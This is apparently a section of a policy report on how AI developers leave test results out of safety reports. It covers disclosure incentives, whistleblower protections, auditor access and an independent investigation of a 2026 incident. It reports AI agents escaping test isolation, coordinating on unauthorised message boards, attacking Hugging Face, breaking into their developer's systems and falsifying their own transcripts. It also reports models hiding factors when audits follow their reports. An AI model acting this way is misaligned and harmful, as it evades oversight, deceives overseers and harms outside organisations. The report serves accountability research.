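The most direct incentive to leave results out comes from limits that trigger costly safeguards. With a limit of 40 per cent, as in the hacking example, scoring 41 instead of 39 may add months of work. Developers are therefore most tempted when a model scores close to the limit, where small choices about settings and retries decide the outcome. Suppose a borderline model exceeds the limit in half of all test runs. A developer that retries once after a bad result, and reports only the last run, will pass three times out of four.

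A pass mark also affects whether developers can gain by staying silent. In Dye's case with q at 0.75, consider a regulator who approves any model that she expects to score at least 0.3. Even if every developer with a passing score publishes it, she will expect the silent developers' models to score 0.33 and approve them all, including every one that failed. If she raises the pass mark to 0.4, she will expect those models to score 0.34 and reject them all. This is unfair to developers that have no result, but they can get one by running the test.

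Release deadlines give developers a reason to avoid delay. A bad result a week before a launch leaves little time to find out whether it was a glitch, and it is tempting to assume that it was. Developers can also benefit from waiting to report a result. Smith cites work by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) on companies that hold information while other news is about to become public. A developer might likewise hold back a bad result until it has a better one to publish alongside it. Individual employees may also have to choose between reporting a problem and meeting the company's deadline.

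Competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone reports honestly. A developer that reports a dangerous ability may have to delay its model while a rival that found the same thing and said nothing goes ahead. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that companies' incentives diverge once they have seen their information, because the benefit of disclosing it then depends on what it shows. This is a reason to have developers commit to publication before anyone runs the test, when none of them knows who will look bad. According to Smith, companies also tend to withhold good news that would help their competitors. For example, a developer might keep secret a cheap training method that removes a dangerous behaviour, which would leave reviewers less able to judge other developers' safeguards.

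*Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* models the trade-off between disclosing and withholding information that a company faces when it first sells shares to the public. Disclosing more can reduce the risk that ordinary investors face from better-informed ones, who are better at picking the good offerings. But strategically withholding information can raise the price the company expects to get. For an AI developer, a test result that threatened to delay its main product would greatly affect that price. Dye would call such a result proprietary, because publishing it could change future earnings, so his theory explains only part of the temptation to hide it.

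Liability for known risks may be the most damaging incentive, because it can discourage a company from learning about a risk as well as from reporting it. If a model causes harm, a memo showing that the developer foresaw the harm could help the people suing the developer. The developer may therefore prefer not to test for a risk, or not to write down the result. But a company that breaks a duty to report can be penalized for that alone, and some regulators reduce penalties for companies that report themselves. Whether the law encourages silence on balance therefore depends on how it treats companies that find and report risks compared with companies that avoid learning about them.

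### How an audit can reward silence

An auditor with limited time will naturally look hardest at the problems that the developer has reported, which can punish the developer for reporting them. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out this effect in a small and unusually clean setting, AI models' explanations of their own answers. Applying their result to companies is an analogy.

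In one example, a model reads about two job candidates and predicts which one a manager will hire. It then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each factor, such as the candidates' identity, lateness or experience, influenced its answer. A verifier checks a factor by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. If changing a candidate's race and gender never alters the answer, the measured influence of identity is 0. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its report and the measured influence.

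The verifier can't check every factor, so she might concentrate on those rated important in the model's report. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time, and she tests each factor she checks with three replacements. Three replacements can't produce a measurement of exactly one half, so even a truthful report of 0.5 loses about 0.08 points on average whenever she checks it. A report of 0 loses nothing, because she never checks it. If she instead picks factors without regard to the report, a false 0 loses about 0.33 points per check, while the truthful report still loses only 0.08, so the model scores better by reporting truthfully.

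Zhang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated agent that always chose the report with the highest expected score. When checks followed the report, the agent gave the true influence for 63 per cent of factors and reported the rest as zero. When checks ignored the report, it was always truthful. Reserving 10 per cent of the checking budget for checks that ignored the report raised truthful reporting to about 98 per cent without adding checks. Giving the agent a bonus for each factor that it reported and the verifier checked was less successful, because the agent began to exaggerate factors that had no influence.

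They then tested five commercial language models. When the models saw a table of the expected payoffs, they almost always chose to hide everything under the first rule and to tell the truth under the rule that ignored the report. The effect was much weaker when they had to work out the incentives for themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models follow this incentive when someone points it out than that they discover it on their own. The mathematical proof is also narrower than the headline result. It shows that reserving some checks makes full honesty better than hiding everything, but the evidence that honesty also beats partial distortion comes from simulations.

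The analogy with companies is useful because reporting a problem to an auditor brings questions, requests for transcripts and perhaps a delay, even if the developer has handled the problem well. If unreported problems bring none of this, a developer that reports honestly has a harder audit than one that stays silent. An auditor could reduce the difference by spending some time on things the developer never mentioned. The warning about bonuses also seems relevant, since a regulator that gave credit for each problem reported might get many trivial ones.

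The analogy fails in one important way, because the verifier in the experiment has a complete list of factors before the model reports anything and can pick one that the model then reported as unimportant. An auditor of an AI company can't pick at random from tests that the developer has left out and she doesn't know about. She would first need a complete list, and nothing in the experiment suggests that 10 per cent of her time would be enough.

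### What pulls the other way

Companies often volunteer bad news, which they would almost never do if these incentives were all that mattered. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the standard theories can't explain how frequently managers forecast poor earnings. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they disclose late. The finding is good evidence that the theories leave something out, but we may not learn much about AI safety from it, because investors soon see a company's actual earnings and can compare them with the forecast. A developer that hides evidence of a rare but catastrophic risk may go years without anything happening to expose it.

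Repeated dealings should reduce selective reporting somewhat. Grossman assumed that the seller would never meet the buyer again because this makes the strongest case for silence. An evaluator who returns for each new model can compare what the developer tells her with what it told her before, and a developer that expects to need her again has a reason not to mislead her. This works less well if her findings stay confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that full confidentiality may make developers more willing to host a review, but they would then face no public pressure to act on serious concerns. Repeated dealings may also have the opposite effect if the evaluator goes easy on the developer because she wants to be invited back.

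Customers can discourage selective reporting more than most reviewers can, because they can treat a missing result as a failure and buy from someone else. If a few large buyers refused any model that came without a full list of tests, the unravelling argument would start to hold for the risks they care about. These are likely to be risks to the buyers themselves, such as data leaks and unreliable answers. A bank has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that a model won't help a stranger make a weapon.

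Grossman showed that when quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who doesn't. An AI developer could offer a warranty against ordinary failures, but a warranty against catastrophe would be worth no more than the company could pay.

The risk of a leak also makes silence less attractive. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Suppose a developer has withheld a score of 0.3 because reviewers rate silent developers at 0.33. If an outside researcher then finds a serious flaw and reviewers lower that rating to 0.2, the developer gains by publishing its 0.3, but doing so reveals that it may have had the score all along. A developer that expects this to happen within months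 has a good reason to publish at the start. Few would expect discovery to take decades, as it did at DuPont, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's release may not look much beyond it.

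## Pressure on staff and protection for those who speak

A company can leave a result out of a report only if the people who know about the result go along with the omission or never find out what the report contains. Most of them gain little from a misleading report. But they work to deadlines, need their managers' approval, have signed confidentiality agreements and own shares in the company. These pressures bring their incentives closer to the company's and can discourage people who might otherwise tell a reviewer what they saw.

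### How pressure reaches the person with the evidence

In the hacking test example, the engineer who ran the fifth setting got 44 per cent, above the developer's limit of 40. Repeating the test would take a week, and the launch is in three days. Nobody has asked her to hide anything, but if she insists on the repeat, she holds up her colleagues over a number that may be a glitch. If she writes "unconfirmed" next to it and schedules the repeat for after the launch, nobody is angry with her.

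Her note then goes through an approval chain. Her team lead might shorten it to "one elevated result, under review", and the person drafting the report for the outside evaluator might change that to "no consistent evidence that the model exceeds the limit". Each edit is easy to defend, and the last editor may never have seen the score. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, made a similar complaint about research publishing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes him on the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what the company considered fit to publish. That is one former employee's account, and it concerns research rather than reports to reviewers.

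Developers also restrict what each employee can see, with good reason, because thieves and foreign governments want their models. But to recognise a material omission, someone has to know both what the test found and what the company told the reviewer. If need-to-know rules stop the engineer who ran the test from seeing the report, and the person who sends the report from seeing the full results, neither may notice the omission. Legal protection for whistleblowers won't help then, because neither knows there is anything to report. Developers could fix much of this by letting the staff who ran a test read the passage that describes it. This would reveal little to them, since they already know the result.

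Suppose the engineer does read the report and sees the problem. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell outsiders, but the evaluator has probably signed one too, so she may not know whether the evaluator counts as an outsider. A careful employee would ask her manager or the legal department, and the people who approved the report would then decide whether she could tell the evaluator.

If an employee thinks that speaking out carries a 10 per cent chance of losing shares worth $2 million, her expected loss is $200,000, while the risk she would reduce falls mostly on strangers. Her shares may also lose value if a launch is delayed, so she has a financial reason to stay silent even when her job is safe.

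### OpenAI's exit agreements

The sum of $2 million is realistic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for stronger protection, reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly that much when he left OpenAI. He could have lost shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a promise goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it can cover criticism based on public facts. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements.

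Former staff can be a reviewer's best source, since they know what happened and no longer depend on the company for a job. If they have signed away the right to criticise it, the reviewer can't tell whether a former employee is silent because they have nothing to report or because they promised not to speak.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Kokotajlo told the New York Times that some of those still at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation (*OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, 2024, as carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser). The letter argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight"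 (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). It also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Platformer objected that the signatories accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. People bound by confidentiality agreements can't disclose much, but readers still couldn't check a serious charge. The letter's proposals are easier to assess. One was an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An outside evaluator such as METR would fit the last description quite well.

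### The warnings about test monitoring

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

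Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The remarks the newspaper published do not address the emails.

The evidence for the warnings is good, because reporters saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on two anonymous employees. Nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the attack, and a newspaper is more likely to hear about warnings that came true than about the many that didn't. But a reviewer would have wanted to know about these emails even if the employees had been wrong. If she had received only the test results, she would probably have assumed that the company was watching the models closely.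 If she had known that its own staff doubted this, she would have asked about the monitoring logs next. An unresolved objection from the people running a test is material by the definition used here.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gives both sides.

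OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a note of 9 October, which the Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

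The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't removed that access when she asked, and she told the executive as soon as she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

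In a joint letter, the three also denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they dealt with outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The Financial Express also reports their claim that OpenAI was still writing some of its policies during the investigation.

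By 9 October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. METR declined to comment. OpenAI may have decent reasons for saying so little, since publishing the details could expose confidential information or invite a lawsuit. The researchers chose what to put in their letter, and outsiders can't see the company's records to check whether they left anything out. thezvi, a newsletter on AI, reported that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but this is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

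Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule and be fired for it only because the company dislikes whom they were talking to. The best evidence would be whether other employees handled information the same way and kept their jobs, which only OpenAI can show.

Earlier cases have some of the same features. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner claims he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections played no part. These cases look like a pattern, but it is hard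 to say how much they prove without knowing how often OpenAI dismisses other staff for similar offences.

The three researchers also say that their dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the claim comes from people in dispute with the company, but it is plausible. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. If he could be dismissed for how he did it, and nobody explains what he did wrong, his colleagues are safest saying as little as possible to any evaluator. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

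Some staff still spoke. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if that hurt the company.

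Mills's sources are anonymous, and their fears about executives are not evidence that either company misled a reviewer. A reporter usually can't check a source's claims against the transcripts, but an evaluator with good access sometimes can. If staff feel safer talking to reporters than to evaluators, evaluators miss information they could have checked, and the public is left with claims it has no way to verify. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

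### Investigations run by lawyers

Even when a company takes a warning seriously and investigates, the findings may not reach a reviewer. Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and in the United States a related rule protects material it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A report by the company's own engineers on a failure may end up in court, but if a law firm hires experts to do the same investigation and directs their work, the company can argue that the report is part of its legal advice. Privilege doesn't cover underlying facts, such as the logs from the night of an attack, even if a lawyer has read them, but it can cover the document that explains what the logs mean.

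The best evidence on how this affects investigations comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, kept the investigators' conclusions from most of the client's staff, and refused to give outsiders anything in writing, though interviews can't show how common each practice is. A company whose lawyers work this way has less to disclose, but its security team may also learn less about preventing the next attack.

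A 2020 US court decision probably encouraged such caution. After a breach at Capital One, the court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs a report by the security firm Mandiant, although a law firm had directed Mandiant's work. One reason was that the bank would have needed much the same report for business purposes. The bank had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its outside accountant. A lawyer reading that decision would advise an AI developer not to show an incident report to an evaluator, because the company might lose its privilege by sharing it. Evaluators' access terms may exclude privileged material for the same reason.

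The way a company sets up an investigation also affects what staff are willing to tell investigators. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023 and then reinstated him. A law firm investigated and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, recalled that some of the directors who dismissed him had accused him of "withholding information". If staff could not speak confidentially, the investigation was poorly suited to testing that accusation.

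Ezell and Bucknall list expanding legal privilege as one policy option. This could remove the need to put a lawyer in charge of an investigation, but it would also make bad results easier to hide. It would be safer to have engineers write a plain factual account of each incident, which reviewers always receive, and let lawyers write their advice separately. The developer should also list every investigation it has opened, so that a reviewer at least knows a privileged report exists.

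### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws can reduce the risk of speaking, though they can't make anyone speak. The main measures for frontier AI are California's SB 53, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive and a bill before the US Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force, and applies to the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |
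| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of EU law and attempts to conceal them | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a serious danger |
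| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | An internal channel or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress, or internally |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

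SB 53 covers the fewest people. An engineer who finds a hidden result while working on billing software may fall outside it. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise its danger threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw an attack like the one on Hugging Face might have struggled to argue that it would do that much harm. But SB 53 separately protects reports that a developer has violated the act, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in a risk role therefore has a fairly good claim to protection if she tells the attorney general that her company published a misleading safety report, even if the danger is uncertain.

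Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the developer to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees, who rarely have proof of a manager's motives. The EU directive also puts the burden of proof on the employer. It covers reasonable suspicions as well as proven breaches, and nobody can sign away its protection in an exit agreement. But it leaves the rules on legal privilege unchanged, so it doesn't lift the confidentiality of an investigation run by a law firm.

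The US bill would help people who report something dangerous but legal. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, a standard that Sayidali and colleagues trace to existing protections for federal employees. The version published by the U.S. Congress would ban dismissal, blacklisting and harassment, and would also cover former staff and contractors. Whistleblowers wouldn't have to prove that anyone broke the law, Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They would have six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but would get no reward for reporting.

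LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists double back pay and reinstatement among the bill's remedies, but for many AI researchers the larger loss would be their shares. Kokotajlo resigned and refused to sign an agreement, so he had no lost wages to double. Unless the courts treated the loss of his shares as retaliation and compensated him for it, the bill's main remedies would have done little for him.

Congress had not passed any of this by the latest reports. Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to fast-track his original bill by unanimous consent. The Legal 500 described the original bill as still pending on 5 November. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills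 that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

A federal law could also weaken the protection that California's SB 53 gives employees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on catastrophic risk, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. Whether SB 53's protection would survive depends on the bill's final wording. Lau and colleagues say that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than it is.

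### Telling an evaluator what the report left out

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who tells an outside evaluator about a missing result. Suppose the engineer tells an embedded evaluator, "There was a fifth setting, and it scored 44 per cent." SB 53 would have protected her if she had told her manager or the state attorney general instead, as long as she reasonably believed that the omission violated the act. But it does not clearly cover telling a private evaluator, who is neither a public authority nor her colleague, even if they share an office.

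Whether the law protects an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator depends on who employs the evaluator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the federal government, so under SB 53 telling its testers might count as telling a federal authority, while telling the UK AI Security Institute would not. The federal bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect reports to recipients that include regulatory and law enforcement agencies, but the Center is arguably neither. It would also protect internal reports, according to Congress Docket, which tracks the House version. A lawyer might argue that an evaluator with a company laptop counts as internal, but an employee who relied on that argument would risk being unprotected.

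The EU directive comes closest to a solution, because it allows an outside organisation to run a company's internal reporting channel. A developer could give that role to its evaluator. Without such an arrangement, a private conversation with an evaluator does not count as an internal report, a report to the authorities or a public disclosure.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed illustrate the gap. If any of them could show that warnings to executives contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 might shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, provided the warnings concerned a risk or violation the law covers. If Korbak was dismissed for how he talked to METR, the law would probably not help him, even though a frank conversation with METR may have helped the investigation more than another email to an executive.

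Legislators could close the gap by adding evaluators and statutory auditors to the list of people whom staff may tell. Developers would object that this lets any employee hand trade secrets to anyone who claims to be a safety researcher. That objection is fair, but a narrow rule would meet it. The rule could protect staff only when they give information relevant to a review to evaluators whom the developer has engaged or the law has appointed, and who have agreed to keep secrets. It would not protect an employee who copied a model or sent its training code to a friend.

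Developers can protect staff without waiting for legislation. A developer's contract with an evaluator could promise that the developer won't punish staff for answering truthfully or volunteering relevant results, and the developer could tell every employee about the promise. The contract should also let staff enforce the promise themselves, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract may not want to sue on their behalf.

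## What developers observe and what reviewers are shown

An evaluator who hears from staff about a missing result still needs the records to check it, time to read them, and enough computing power to search them. A reviewer can therefore have generous access of one kind and none of another.

### Nine parts of the access gap

The table lists nine things that a developer has and a reviewer may lack and, for each, a conclusion the reviewer couldn't support without it.

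| What the reviewer may lack | A conclusion she can't support without it |
|---|---|
| Model version: every checkpoint, and a record of which one is in use | "These results apply to the model that people are using." |
| Model internals: the calculations behind each answer | "The developer sent us the model's real answer to our question." |
| Written reasoning: what the model wrote while working | "The model broke the rule by accident." |
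| Training records: what the model did in training and what earned rewards | "Training did not encourage this behaviour." |
| Internal deployment: logs of how the company uses its own models | "The model has caused no problems inside the company." |
| Staff: conversations with the people who ran the tests | "Nobody who ran the tests disagrees with the report." |
| Time: enough days to follow up what she finds | "We looked into every odd result." |
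| Data: the full set of transcripts, or as many queries as she needs | "This behaviour is rare." |
| Computing power: enough to rerun tests and search the records | "We searched every transcript for this behaviour." |

A reviewer who wrote any of these conclusions without the necessary access might be right, but she would be repeating the developer's claim rather than checking it. Extra access of another kind often doesn't help. She can't learn how an unreleased model behaved last month by reading the released model's written reasoning, or find out from a complete set of transcripts that the engineers thought the test was too easy. Written reasoning can be good evidence that a model broke a rule deliberately, but it is weaker evidence that a model didn't, because a model may not write down everything that influences its actions.

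### How much access an audit needs

Researchers used to discuss access mostly in terms of the model itself. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send the model queries and read the answers, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal calculations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes three positions in that earlier debate: some researchers considered black-box access the minimum for an audit, some argued that it was too little for a rigorous one, and others thought the access needed depended on the research.

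Earlier evidence on whether deeper access helps evaluators was mixed. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's training data and weights (the numbers it learned in training) uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Another comparison found that white-box methods of detecting deception were only slightly better than black-box ones. This debate made most sense when outside evaluators rarely got more than an ordinary user's access. Some now get much more and need to know which kinds of access are worth negotiating for.

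Goyal and colleagues measured how much model access, data and computing power each improve an audit, and whether more of one can make up for less of another. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied these three resources. Access ranged from the model's final answer to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power was the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

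One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of access to internals makes sense, because the fairness gap depends only on the model's answers, which an auditor can see without that access.

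Another task was to catch a developer that reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. Each probe was scored by the chance that it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's internals raised the score to about 0.7 on average across all probe sizes and amounts of data, but an auditor relying on an average probe would still have made many mistakes.

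For the last task, the probe had to detect lies by four large language models that anyone can download. Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, the one closest to the output. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly worse than the 0.92 scored with 100 transcripts and that one layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, the probe scored 0.98. These high scores came from tests on the same kind of lie that the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. For some of these other kinds, more access or more transcripts made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples.

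Goyal and colleagues conclude that there is an "exchange rate" between the three resources, which could give auditors and developers room to negotiate. The rate depends heavily on the claim under review. Getting more queries instead of access to internals would be a good trade for the auditor in the fairness audit but worthless in the manipulation audit. Before setting a general level of access, a regulator should therefore decide what an auditor has to establish.

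The numbers probably won't carry over to frontier models. Two of the tasks used tiny models with only five inputs. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs, which an auditor couldn't pick out without already knowing the right answers. On the other hand, better methods might get more from the same resources. More importantly for selective reporting, the probe received some response to every query. The manipulation task involved a developer that lies, but no task involved one that leaves things out.

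### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually good evidence about reviewers' access because the investigators recorded what they received, when they received it and what they never saw.

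OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator control of the internal software repository that the agents used to communicate, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. These dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May. They also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

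The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered:

- the models involved
- their instructions
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- any concealment
- any collaboration
- whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misconduct

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The request was reasonable because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and agents given impossible tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat. But the answer could also make the company look better by shifting some of the blame from the model to the test.

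The agreement left out three questions from a list METR had previously published of what an investigation like this might ask: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or how well the company was investigating and fixing the problem.

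### How two days became six

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began their first visit, which ended on 31 July, with about 80 selected transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a fuller copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, which came late on the final day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together.

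On 3 August the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. To save time, they offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them to come back with questions about the data they already had.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. They told OpenAI that their transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It had selected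 the original transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find dramatic moments quickly but gave no reason to expect a complete set.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Some duplicated ones they already had, so the total came to about 1,300. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data. By their estimate, the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but the investigators could read only a little over 90 per cent of it because parts of transcripts were missing.

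The fuller data changed the findings as well as adding detail. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also realised that a label in the messages, which they had taken for a project stage, was one agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a report with plenty of warnings but missed one of their most important results.

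The missing transcripts were therefore a material omission while the gap lasted. They are harder to call selective reporting, because nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI picked the first transcripts to support a particular conclusion. OpenAI also helped measure the gap and then filled most of it. METR describes the company's staff as very forthcoming, but it also says that it depends on good relationships with developers and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. Its praise is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than OpenAI's willingness to supply more data.

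### Unreliable records

Even the fuller data had serious weaknesses. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but subtle ones would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset to an earlier state and erased what had happened since. None had a timestamp for each action. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct the timestamps, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that the company retrieved.

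OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by the previous day agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could probably have deleted messages. METR thinks they probably did not, since it saw several failed attempts and no successful ones, but it had no transcripts from 19 July and could not rule this out. Agents also communicated in a few other places. OpenAI estimated that the copy contained at least 95 per cent of the messages sent through the internal repository. This estimate was consistent with what METR saw, but METR did not examine it carefully.

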